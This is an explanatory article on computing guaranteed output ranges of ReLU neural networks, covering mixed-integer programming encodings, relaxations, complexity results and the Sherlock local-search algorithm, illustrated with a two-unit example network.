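# Computing guaranteed output ranges of neural networks with mixed-integer programming and local search

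## What is a network's output range, and why is it hard to compute?

Output range analysis is a branch of neural network verification that takes a trained network and a set of allowed inputs, and computes an interval that provably contains every output the network can produce on that set. Engineers want such intervals because networks now control physical machines, and an output outside the expected limits can lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle past its rating. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives both examples and introduces Sherlock, a tool that computes output ranges. A second line of work starts from Reluplex, a solver for yes-or-no questions about the same networks. Both approaches face the same difficulty, which appears even in a network of two units.

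### Networks, input sets and linear programs

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and adds a constant, the bias. The result z is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies an activation function, here the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs max(z, 0). A unit is active when z is at least 0 and inactive otherwise. The output layer forms one last weighted sum and applies no ReLU. With the weights of each layer collected in a matrix W and the biases in a vector b, a network with k hidden layers computes

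z₁ = max(W₀x + b₀, 0), z₂ = max(W₁z₁ + b₁, 0), …, F(x) = W_k z_k + b_k.

Verification starts after training has ended, so all the weights and biases are known numbers and only the input x varies.

One small network will serve as an example from here on. It has a single input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(x, 0), h₂ = max(−x, 0), y = 2h₁ + h₂.

For positive x, the second unit outputs 0 and y = 2x. For negative x, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x. The graph is a V that falls from 1 at x = −1 to 0 at the origin, then rises to 2 at x = 1. The output range, from the smallest to the largest value of y, is therefore [0, 2].

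The allowed inputs form a polyhedron P, the set of all x that satisfy the linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. In the example, these are x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1. With several inputs, P is often a box that gives each input its own lower and upper limit, but it can also relate inputs to each other, for instance by requiring that one speed never exceed another. P must be closed and bounded so that F, which is continuous, attains a largest and a smallest value in P.

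A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising a linear function of real-valued variables under linear constraints. Solvers handle even large LPs efficiently. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some variables must be integers, here only 0 or 1. MILPs are much harder to solve, and the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. But they can also express much more. A 0/1 variable can represent whether a unit is active, which is how Dutta and colleagues turn a whole network into a MILP.

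### The problem, stated exactly

Range estimation takes a network F, an input polyhedron P and a tolerance δ > 0. It asks for an interval [ℓ, u] with two properties:

- ℓ ≤ F(x) ≤ u for every x in P;
- u ≤ max F + δ and ℓ ≥ min F − δ, where the maximum and minimum run over P.

The first property makes the interval a safe over-approximation, meaning it contains every reachable output and possibly some unreachable ones. The second rules out uselessly wide intervals, such as minus a billion to a billion, which would satisfy the first property for most networks. With δ = 0.1, a correct answer for the example has u between 2 and 2.1 and ℓ between −0.1 and 0. A method for computing u can also compute ℓ, because the minimum of F is minus the maximum of −F, and flipping the signs of the output layer's weights and bias turns F into −F.

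Verification researchers judge a method by whether it is sound, meaning it never certifies a false property, and complete, meaning it settles every property given enough time. Suppose an engineer needs to know that y never exceeds some limit c. If range estimation returns u ≤ c, the first property of the interval proves the claim, so the method is sound. It is complete only up to the tolerance δ, because when the true maximum is less than δ below c, the method may return a u slightly above c and leave a true claim unproved. Trying again with a smaller δ works unless the maximum equals c exactly.

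### Sampling errs on one side, interval arithmetic on the other

The obvious way to estimate a network's output range is to run the network on many inputs and record the smallest and largest outputs. Each recorded value is an actual output, so the largest can't exceed the true maximum, but it can fall short by any amount. Sampling therefore can't guarantee a range, because a guaranteed range must contain every possible output.

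The shortfall can be large even for tiny networks. Adding three hidden units to the example can create a spike of height 1 and width two millionths at, say, x = 0.9, which raises the maximum from 2 to about 2.8. A hundred thousand random samples from [−1, 1] would miss that spike about nine times in ten. A spike this narrow requires very large weights, but with more inputs, sampling can miss a much less steep bump. A bump one tenth as wide as P in each of ten directions fills only one ten-billionth of P's volume. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made the same objection to earlier testing of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points when a network's inputs are continuous.

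Climbing uphill from each sample improves the estimate but still doesn't guarantee finding the maximum. In the example, a search that starts at x = −0.5 and follows the slope upwards ends at x = −1 with y = 1, and nearby points give no sign that y reaches 2 on the other side.

Interval arithmetic computes an interval that contains the network's output range. Starting from the limits on the inputs, it computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of each value with a positive weight and the lower limit of each value with a negative weight, and the lower limit does the reverse. A ReLU turns limits [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The method needs one pass through the layers and takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

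In the example, both pre-activations, x and −x, lie in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1]. The pass therefore bounds the output 2h₁ + h₂ between 0 and 2·1 + 1 = 3. The interval [0, 3] is correct because it contains the true range, but its upper end is 50% higher than the true maximum of 2.

The excess arises because interval arithmetic keeps separate limits on h₁ and h₂ and discards the relationship between them. An output of 3 would require both units to equal 1 at the same input, but h₁ = 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ = 1 only at x = −1. At least one of the units outputs 0 at every input, and their sum equals |x|, which never exceeds 1. Including the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 would give the correct maximum of 2. In deeper networks, the inflated limits of one layer become the input to the next, so the excess tends to grow with depth.

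Interval arithmetic is therefore sound but incomplete. It proves y ≤ 3 but cannot prove y ≤ 2.5, which is also true. It is still useful as a first step because it is fast, and Dutta and colleagues use it to get the rough pre-activation bounds that their MILP needs.

### A network is a patchwork of affine functions

In principle, the output range can be computed exactly. An active ReLU passes its pre-activation on unchanged, and an inactive one outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, every layer is therefore affine, meaning linear plus a constant, and so is the whole network. The inputs that produce a given pattern of active units form a region where F has a constant slope, so F is a piecewise affine function.

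Each region is a polyhedron, possibly without some of its boundary. Dutta and colleagues prove this layer by layer. In the first layer, whether a unit is active or inactive depends on a linear inequality in x. Within a region where every first-layer unit's state is fixed, that layer's outputs are affine in x, so the conditions on the second layer are also linear inequalities in x. The same argument applies to each later layer. Maximizing F over a region, with its boundary included, is therefore an LP. One could find the maximum over all of P by listing the patterns, solving one LP for each and keeping the largest value.

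The example has two units, so there are four conceivable activation patterns. Only h₁ is active when x > 0, and only h₂ is active when x < 0. At x = 0, both pre-activations are 0, so both units count as active. No input makes both inactive. The two regions larger than a single point have maximum outputs of 2 and 1, so the maximum over all inputs is 2.

The method breaks down because m units have 2^m conceivable patterns. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified for ACAS Xu have five inputs and 300 ReLUs each, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Most of these correspond to no input, like the fourth pattern in the example, and geometry limits how many do. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of order n^(hd) on the number of regions for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of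 n units. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, that is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, which is far fewer than 10⁹⁰ but still far too many to list.

### Why no clever shortcut is likely

A problem with a huge number of cases can still be easy. A box in 300 dimensions has 2³⁰⁰ corners, but an LP solver finds the best one by visiting only a few. Showing that there is no comparable shortcut for networks requires an argument from complexity theory.

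The argument concerns a yes-or-no version of the problem, which is deciding whether any allowed input produces an allowed output, given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it efficiently. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

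Katz and colleagues showed that the network question is this hard by translating 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals by "or", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. In the translation each variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. Each clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes a small piece of network that computes

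c = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and c = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU's pre-activation is 0 or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and c = 1. The construction depends on the flat half of the ReLU, which makes one true literal count as much as three. The output layer adds up the clause results. For a formula with r clauses, the network can output r exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true.

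This assumes that the inputs are 0 or 1, whereas linear constraints can only confine them to the interval from 0 to 1. Katz and colleagues added an extra piece of network for each input, intended to exclude all values except those very close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that it excludes nothing. Every input can therefore be ½, which makes every literal ½, whether negated or not. The three literals of each clause then add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and every formula would appear to have a solution. Sälzer and Lange fix this by computing max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ for each input x and requiring the result to be 0. Between 0 and 1, this expression equals |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at the two ends. Katz and colleagues fixed the construction differently in a later version of their paper.

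The original proof had a second gap, though neither gap overturned the theorem. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues proposed the input as the certificate, but gave no reason why a suitable input should have a short description rather than endless digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per unit and can be checked by solving one LP. Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number is fixed, there are only a fixed number of patterns to try, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

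The result carries over from the yes-or-no question to output ranges. In the longer version of their work, Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, compress the construction into a single hidden layer with one output. For a formula with v variables, the network computes

F(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the sum of the literals in clause j and two ReLUs produce each absolute value. The first sum is at most v/2 and reaches it only when every input is 0 or 1. The second sum takes nothing away only when every clause holds. So the upper end of the output range equals v/2 if the formula has a solution and lies below v/2 if it has none. Whoever can compute that number can solve 3-SAT.

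The problem stays hard even if the range only has to be accurate to within a tolerance δ. Suppose the formula has no solution and each clause contains three different variables. If we round each coordinate of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1, some clause fails at the rounded point. If that clause's three variables lie a total distance e from their rounded values, the clause's sum is at most e, so the clause subtracts at least 1 − e. The first sum is already at least e below its maximum of v/2, so the output is at most v/2 − 1. A gap of 1 therefore separates solvable formulas from unsolvable ones, and a range computed with any δ below 1 is enough to tell which kind a formula is. Multiplying the output weights by a thousand widens the gap to a thousand. Froese, Grillo and colleagues prove that approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard when the inputs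 are unrestricted.

Simple input sets do not make the problem easier either. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that verification stays hard with one hidden layer and one output for every input set that contains even a small open region, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs and not from the shape of P. Having few inputs helps somewhat. With d fixed, listing all the regions takes polynomial time, though the exponent grows with d and with the number of layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues show that this listing is essentially the best possible in the worst case under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time. Feeding a network's output back into it makes the problem harder. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), even with only four units per layer,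 approximating the worst-case output is NP-hard for a modest number of rounds, and no algorithm can do it when the number of rounds has no limit.

It matters for safety work that one input is enough to show that a network can exceed a limit, while showing that it never does means accounting for every input. Anyone can check that one input by running the network, but range estimation requires a proof that covers every input, and complexity theorists do not expect such proofs to be short in general.

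These theorems describe the worst case. A network built to encode a logic puzzle may be much harder to analyze than one trained to steer a vehicle, and Katz and colleagues expected from the start that a good solver would do reasonably well in practice. How well solvers do has to be measured experimentally.

### Several outputs: the box and what it hides

Many networks have more than one output. A classifier, for example, gives one score per class. The simplest approach is to compute a range for each output separately. Together these ranges form a box, which is safe because it contains every reachable combination of outputs. The box usually contains unreachable combinations too because, like interval arithmetic, it ignores how the values depend on each other.

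If we treat h₁ and h₂ in the example as two outputs, each has the exact range [0, 1], so the box is the unit square. One of the two values is always 0, so the combinations that can occur lie on the two edges that meet at (0, 0). The corner (1, 1) is the point in the box farthest from these combinations, even though both ranges are exact.

Bounding a linear combination of the outputs removes part of the box. The same range estimation method works, because a weighted sum of outputs can be treated as another output. In the example, the maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 1, which cuts off the corner and leaves a triangle. Bounding further combinations would remove nothing more, because the triangle is already the smallest convex set that contains both edges. The triangle still includes points that no input produces, such as (0.3, 0.3).

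This distinction matters in practice for classifiers. Dutta and colleagues proposed in 2017 to test whether a class can win anywhere in P by checking whether the box contains a point where that class has the highest score, and stated this as an "if and only if". If the box contains no such point, the class can never win, but finding one doesn't prove that the class can win, because the point may be unreachable. The test can therefore raise a false alarm. Take two scores, a = x + 0.5 and b = x, with x in [−1, 1]. Their ranges are [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1, 1], so the box allows b to win. But a − b is 0.5 at every input, so b never wins. Computing the range of a − b directly shows this. For a classifier with ten classes, the ranges of nine such differences are enough to show that the same class wins everywhere in P.

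## How is a network written as a mixed-integer program?

A MILP can describe every activation pattern of a network without listing them, using one 0/1 variable per unit. The solver then selects which patterns to examine. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2018), which describes Sherlock, encodes each unit this way with four linear constraints.

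### Four constraints per unit

Take a single unit, and write a for its pre-activation and z for its output, so that z should equal max(a, 0). Let t be a binary variable that is 1 when the unit is inactive and 0 when it is active, and let M be a large constant, the big-M constant. The constraints are:

- z ≥ a
- z ≤ a + Mt
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ M(1 − t)

If t = 0, the first two constraints become z ≥ a and z ≤ a, so z = a. The third then requires a ≥ 0, which is the condition for an active unit. If t = 1, the last two become z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, so z = 0, and the first requires a ≤ 0. When a = 0, both values of t are allowed and give z = 0.

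The program for a whole network consists of the input constraints Ax ≤ b, these four constraints for every hidden unit, and one equation that defines the output y as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Each a is affine in the previous layer's outputs, so every constraint is linear. The running example needs four real variables (x, h₁, h₂ and y) and two binary variables (t₁ and t₂). Dutta and colleagues show that maximising y under these constraints gives the exact maximum of F over P and an input that attains it. In principle, two MILPs therefore give the exact output range, but the time needed to solve them is an obstacle.

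The trick is much older than neural network verification, and Dutta and colleagues cite optimisation textbooks for it. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, use the same four constraints to decide whether any allowed input produces an output in a given set. They add linear constraints that describe the set, replace the objective with the constant 0 and check whether the program has a solution. They prove that it has one exactly when such an input exists.

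In one test, Lomuscio and Maganti examined a network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its two outputs predict the reward for pushing the cart left or right. They looked for a state in which the pole leans four to five degrees to the right, the cart is slow and near the centre, and the predicted reward for pushing right does not exceed that for pushing left by at least 100. The commercial solver Gurobi found no such state, so the predicted reward for pushing right is always at least 100 higher in that region, subject to a small tolerance for rounding.

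### M must bound the pre-activation in both directions

The case check above left out that the constraints with M also restrict a in the cases where they are supposed to be harmless. When t = 0, z = a, so the fourth constraint, z ≤ M, requires a ≤ M. When t = 1, z = 0, so the second constraint, z ≤ a + M, requires a ≥ −M. If an input gives some unit a pre-activation outside [−M, M], neither value of t satisfies the constraints, and the program silently drops that input from P.

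In the running example, the pre-activations are x and −x. With M = 0.5, the program excludes every x with |x| above 0.5, so its maximum y is 2 · 0.5 = 1, although the true maximum is 2. A solver would report 1 as a proven optimum with no sign of an error, so the method is unsound when M is too small.

M must be at least |a| for every unit and every allowed input, where a is the unit's pre-activation. Dutta and colleagues write only that M must be "larger than the maximum possible output at any node". That condition is too weak because a ReLU outputs 0 however negative its pre-activation is. For example, a unit that computes max(x − 0.8, 0) for x in [−1, 1] never outputs more than 0.2, so M = 0.5 meets the stated condition. But the pre-activation falls to −1.8, and the program excludes every x below 0.3.

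The slip is probably only in the wording. The same passage derives M from norms of the weight matrices and a box around P, and a norm bounds a weighted sum from both above and below. With the biases added, this estimate is large enough. Lomuscio and Maganti require only a "sufficiently large" M and do not say how to find one.

### Branch and cut

A MILP solver begins by letting each t take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the MILP into an LP, called its LP relaxation. Every solution of the MILP also satisfies the relaxation, so the relaxation's maximum is an upper bound on the MILP's maximum. If every t in the LP's solution is 0 or 1, the bound is exact and the solver stops.

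Otherwise the solver has to get rid of the fractional solution. It can branch by picking a variable with a fractional value and creating two subproblems, one with that variable fixed at 0 and the other at 1. Or it can add a cutting plane, a linear inequality that the fractional solution violates but every 0/1 solution satisfies. Solvers such as Gurobi do both, which is called branch and cut.

The subproblems form a tree. The solver abandons a node when its LP has no solution, or when its upper bound is no better than the best true solution found so far, since nothing below that node can then improve on that solution. Dutta and colleagues conclude that speed depends mainly on finding good solutions early, so they add a local search to the solver.

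The choice of M decides how useful the relaxation is. Suppose the question is whether y can reach 2.1 in the running example, so the solver may discard any node whose bound is below 2.1. For a fractional t, a unit's output has two upper limits, a + Mt and M(1 − t). Raising t loosens one and tightens the other, so z can be largest where they meet, at t = (M − a)/(2M). There the limit is

z ≤ (a + M)/2.

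Applying this to both units gives y ≤ (x + M) + (M − x)/2. The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals (3M + 1)/2.

With M = 1, the smallest safe value, the bound at the root of the tree is 2. That is below 2.1, so the solver answers "no" after a single node. This bound is also better than the 3 that interval arithmetic gave, because the LP makes both units use the same x. With M = 10 the root bound is 15.5. The LP reaches it by setting t₁ = 0.45 and t₂ = 0.55, which makes both units partly active at once, and the solver has to branch:

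| Variables fixed | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| none (root) | 15.5 |
| t₁ = 0 | 6.5 |
| t₁ = 1 | 5.5 |
| t₁ = 0, t₂ = 0 | 0 |
| t₁ = 0, t₂ = 1 | 2 |
| t₁ = 1, t₂ = 0 | 1 |
| t₁ = 1, t₂ = 1 | 0 |

Only the last four bounds are below 2.1, so the search visits all seven nodes of the tree. A large M slows the search but doesn't change the answer, except through the rounding errors that very large constants can cause. Six extra nodes add little time, but each further unit that the relaxation leaves undecided can double the size of the tree.

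A good cutting plane can tighten the loose bound caused by a large M. The inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, which also corrected the interval arithmetic bound, is one example. Adding it to the program with M = 10 lowers the root bound from 15.5 to 2, and the search again ends at the first node.

### Separate bounds and the triangle relaxation

A single M for the whole network is wasteful, since most units have pre-activations far smaller than the largest one. Even a separate M for each unit is wasteful when the unit's range is lopsided. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, therefore use a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each pre-activation. In the notation used here, their upper constraints are

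z ≤ a − lt and z ≤ u(1 − t).

If l ≥ 0, the unit is active on all of P and z = a. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive on all of P and z = 0. Neither kind needs a binary variable, so only the remaining units, which Tjeng and colleagues call unstable, add binary variables to the search.

The relaxation of an unstable unit has a simple shape. The constraint z ≤ u(1 − t) means that t ≤ 1 − z/u. Since −l is positive, the other constraint is loosest when t is as large as possible, and substituting that value gives z ≤ a − l(1 − z/u). Solving for z yields

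z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, it encloses the graph of the ReLU in a triangle, so this is called the triangle relaxation. Tjeng and colleagues note that a 2017 verifier by Ehlers used the same shape. No convex relaxation based only on l and u can be tighter. For a pre-activation between −10 and 1, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.91 at a = 0, where the true output is 0. The symmetric constant M = 10 would allow an output of up to 5.

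Solving two LPs per unit gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic but takes longer. The LPs minimise and maximise the unit's pre-activation over the relaxation of all earlier layers. Tjeng and colleagues run interval arithmetic first and solve the LPs only if the interval contains 0, because tightening the bounds of a stable unit gains nothing. They skip the second LP if the first shows that the unit is stable. They need no LPs in the first layer, because interval arithmetic is exact there when the inputs vary independently.

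They measured the effect of each idea by removing it. The test network classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and had 4,804 ReLUs. For each image, the verifier had to determine whether changing every pixel by at most 0.1 could change the predicted digit.

| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image | Mean nodes explored |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.52 s | 1.9 |
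| LPs for every unit, no interval arithmetic first | 7.77 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds computed over all possible images | 57.96 s | 650 |
| M = max(−l, u) in place of separate l and u | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The third row leaves out 3,593 seconds that the verifier spent once on bounds it could reuse for every image. The last row shows a slowdown by a factor of 1,300. Nearly all of that time (4,465 seconds) went into computing bounds, and 133 seconds went into the final search. A loose relaxation of earlier layers also loosens the bounds of later layers, because the LPs that compute those bounds use the relaxation.

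Tjeng and colleagues had no code to run from earlier MILP tools, including Sherlock, so the last row is their estimate of how those tools would perform. It imitates only the encoding and leaves out Sherlock's local search. However, the 2018 Sherlock paper describes a single M for all units, which is even looser than a symmetric M per unit.

How a network is trained matters as much as how it is encoded. This one was trained to be robust to small changes, and on average only 121 of its 4,804 units were unstable for a given image. A network with the same architecture but a different robust training procedure had 546 unstable units and took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. The number of ReLUs is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the study had 107,496 units, but the verifier reached its 1,200-second limit on only 0.31% of the images.

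### Stronger constraints for a weighted sum

The triangle is as tight as possible when the solver has no information about a unit's input except a. But a is usually a weighted sum of many values, and the solver has limits on each of them. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) show in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* how much information the triangle discards.

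Their small example is the unit z = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, 0) with both inputs between 0 and 1. The pre-activation lies in [−1.5, 0.5]. At x = (1, 0) it equals −0.5, so the true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows values up to 0.25. The valid inequality z ≤ x₂/2 rules these out. It holds at all four corners of the input square, and since the ReLU of a weighted sum is convex and the right-hand side is linear, it holds throughout the square.

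The triangle relaxation becomes looser as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs between −1 and 1. If half of them are at 1 and half at −1, the pre-activation and output are both 0. The triangle allows an output as high as 50, while the tightest convex relaxation allows only 0 because these input values are a corner of the box of allowed inputs.

One known way to tighten the relaxation is to give each unit two copies of its inputs, one for each state. This makes the relaxation for a single unit as tight as possible, but it also makes the program much larger. A layer of 100 units that takes its inputs from another layer of 100 needs 10,100 real variables instead of 100.

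Anderson and colleagues get the same tightness without extra variables. Each input i contributes one of two terms to an upper limit on z. Write Lᵢ for the end of the input's range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest and Uᵢ for the end that makes it largest. For every subset I of the inputs, the following inequality is valid:

z ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢt) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} wᵢUᵢ)(1 − t).

The subset of all inputs gives z ≤ a − lt, and the empty subset gives z ≤ u(1 − t), so the family contains the two constraints already in use. In the small example, the subset {x₂} gives z ≤ x₂ − 0.5(1 − t). Adding this to z ≤ 0.5(1 − t) cancels t and leaves the missing inequality, 2z ≤ x₂.

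A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ such inequalities, far too many to write down, but the solver only needs the ones that its current fractional solution violates. It finds the most violated one by going through the inputs once and picking the smaller of the two terms for each. The solver can therefore add the inequalities as cutting planes when they help.

These cuts greatly reduced solving time in experiments. Anderson and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with 692 ReLUs and posed 100 robustness questions with a limit of 30 minutes each. The average time, a geometric mean to dampen outliers, was 174 seconds with the new cuts, 890 seconds for the version with copied inputs, and 1,233 seconds for the plain big-M program with Gurobi's general-purpose cuts. The big-M program with Gurobi's cuts left 79 of the 100 questions unfinished. With no cuts of any kind, every run reached the time limit.

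They then trained the same architecture with a penalty on large weights. In that network 73% of the units were stable, up from 28%, and the average times fell to 9 seconds with the new cuts and 435 seconds without them. The speedup from the cuts rose from 7 times to 47 times, so the cuts and the stable units reinforce each other here.

These results come from a small network, and the guarantee of tightness covers only one unit at a time. The relaxation of the whole network can be loose even when each unit's relaxation is as tight as possible, because it links the units of a layer only through the linear constraints on their inputs. In the running example, each unit has a single input, so the triangle is already as tight as possible for each unit, but the network's relaxation still allows h₁ = h₂ = 0.5 at x = 0.

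### Fewer binary variables

All the encodings so far use one binary variable per unstable unit. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses fewer in the last hidden layer. It rewrites the ReLU as (a + |a|)/2 and applies a standard fact about absolute values in an objective function, but the idea is easier to see from the constraints.

Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer has a negative output weight, and the goal is to maximise y. Reducing z increases y, so the LP makes z as small as the constraints z ≥ a and z ≥ 0 allow. This gives z = max(a, 0) without a binary variable or M. If the weight is positive, the LP makes z as large as possible, so the binary variable is still needed to keep z from exceeding max(a, 0). When minimising y, the two cases swap.

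Each unstable unit of the last hidden layer therefore needs a binary variable in only one of the two problems, minimizing or maximizing the output, which halves the layer's total across both. The saving in each problem depends on the signs of the weights. In the running example both weights are positive, so the minimum needs no binary variables and the maximum needs both. Unstable units in earlier layers still need binary variables in both problems, because their outputs appear in constraints and not in the objective.

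Xu and colleagues tested the encoding on ten sets of 100 robustness questions about small image classifiers, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per question. The solver finished between one and six more questions per set than with the standard encoding. Mean time fell by 1.8% to 23.5% counting each timeout as 2,000 seconds, and by 10.0% to 34.4% excluding timeouts. As the paper states them, both encodings use the symmetric constant max(|l|, |u|), so the gain over an encoding with separate bounds is unknown.

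According to the same work, no complete encoding can use fewer binary variables unless P = NP, that is, unless NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Taken literally, this is too strong. In the running example, h₂ is inactive exactly when h₁ is active (at x = 0 either label works), so setting t₂ = 1 − t₁ encodes the maximum with one binary variable, where SART uses two. The claim could hold only in the worst case, where no such relationship between units is available.

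To extend the benefit to earlier layers, Xu and colleagues built a verifier called LayerABS, which computes bounds layer by layer, treating each layer as if it were the last. It starts with fast bound propagation, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and uses the full MILP only if both fail. On six MNIST networks, it had 7 to 22 fewer timeouts per 100 questions than MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, and its mean time was 34% to 58% lower. Most of this improvement comes from trying the simpler methods first, since LayerABS was only 2.8% to 8.6% faster with the new encoding than with the standard one, timeouts included.

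### Other activation functions

The encoding is exact for any function made of straight pieces. Tjeng and colleagues give constraints for the maximum of several values, which image classifiers use to shrink an image between layers. The encoding is also exact for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to 0. Anderson and colleagues extend their cuts to this function.

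Smooth functions need an approximation. Older networks often use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), or tanh, which has a similar S shape but runs from −1 to 1. Dutta and colleagues divide the range of the pre-activation, here called v, into segments. On segment i they replace the curve by a line cᵢv + dᵢ and determine an error εᵢ such that the curve stays within εᵢ of the line. Each segment gets a binary variable sᵢ, and these add up to 1, so the solver must choose exactly one segment. Choosing it forces v to lie in the segment and confines the output z to the band

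cᵢv + dᵢ − εᵢ ≤ z ≤ cᵢv + dᵢ + εᵢ.

A coarse approximation of tanh uses three segments: −1 for v below −1, v between −1 and 1, and 1 for v above 1. The error bound is 0.24 everywhere, which gives a band around the segments that always contains the true curve. The computed range therefore contains every output of the true network. It may be too wide, because the solver can pick any value inside each band, and the excess can build up from layer to layer. The tolerance δ applies to the approximated network. More segments make the bands narrower but add binary variables.

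When the solver chooses a segment, the constraints of the others must have no effect. The published formula does not ensure this, a flaw like the one in the condition on M. It loosens each unused band by 2M_y, where M_y bounds the output of the activation function, but the line of an unused segment can extend far beyond the function's range. For example, if v ranges over [−10, 10] in the three-segment tanh, then M_y = 1. At v = 10 the middle line has the value 10, so its loosened band still requires z ≥ 10 − 0.24 − 2 = 7.76, although tanh never exceeds 1. The program therefore excludes every v above 3.5. The slack has to cover the greatest distance between each extended line and the outputs the other segments allow. In this example, a slack of 10 is enough.

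The flaw did not affect any of the published measurements, because the 2018 implementation of Sherlock handled only ReLU networks.

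## How do local search and the mixed-integer solver work together?

Local search moves from one input to a better one with little computation, but it can stop at a local maximum without detecting it. A MILP solver doesn't get stuck at local maxima, but it may run for a long time before it finds a good solution. Sherlock alternates between the two. Local search raises the best known output, and the solver then either finds an input from which local search can continue or proves that no output is δ or more above the best one.

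### The algorithm

To bound F from above on P, Dutta and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Pick any input x in P.
2. Climb from x by local search to an input x̂, and let û = F(x̂).
3. Ask the MILP solver for any input in P whose output is at least û + δ.
4. If the solver finds such an input, called a witness, make it the new x and return to step 2.
5. If the solver proves that none exists, stop and return u = û + δ.

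Step 3 is easier than maximising F, because the solver can stop at the first input that meets the threshold, even if much better ones exist.

In the running example with δ = 0.1, local search starts at x = −0.5, where the output is 0.5. The graph rises to the left, so the climb ends at x = −1 with û = 1. The first solver call then looks for an input with an output of at least 1.1, and any x from 0.55 upwards qualifies. If it returns x = 0.6, where the output is 1.2, the second climb goes right and ends at x = 1 with û = 2. The second solver call finds no input with an output of at least 2.1, so the algorithm returns u = 2.1.

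The algorithm computes the lower bound the same way, with the directions reversed. Descent from x = −0.5 ends at x = 0, where the output is 0. The solver finds no output of −0.1 or less, so the algorithm returns −0.1. The computed range is [−0.1, 2.1], which contains the true range [0, 2] and extends beyond it by δ at each end.

### Why it stops, and why the bound is safe

The proof requires only that local search returns an input in P whose output is no lower than the starting input's, and that the solver answers step 3 correctly.

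Let u₀ be the output at the first input. Each witness has an output at least δ above the previous û, so after k witnesses û is at least u₀ + kδ. No output exceeds max F, so k is at most (max F − u₀)/δ. One more call ends the loop, so the solver is called at most ⌊(max F − u₀)/δ⌋ + 1 times. Dutta and colleagues give the limit as ⌈(max F − u₀)/δ⌉, which is the same unless δ divides the difference exactly, when it is too small by 1. In the example, (2 − 0.5)/0.1 = 15. If local search never improved the output and every witness just met its threshold, the solver would find 15 witnesses, with outputs 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 2.0, and would need a sixteenth call to rule out 2.1.

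When the loop ends, û is the output of an actual input in P. Therefore û ≤ max F, and u = û + δ ≤ max F + δ. The solver has also just proved that no input in P reaches u, so max F < u. Together these give the guarantee

max F ≤ u ≤ max F + δ.

Only the left-hand inequality matters for safety, and it depends entirely on the solver's last answer. A climb that stops too early leads to a lower threshold and more rounds, but the solver must still rule out every output above the final threshold. Even a programming error that made û too high would only loosen the bound, and running the network once on x̂ would reveal the error.

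An error in the MILP is more dangerous. If M were too small in the running example, say 0.5, then after the first climb the solver would find no witness for the threshold 1.1, and the algorithm would return 1.1 as an upper bound even though the function reaches 2.

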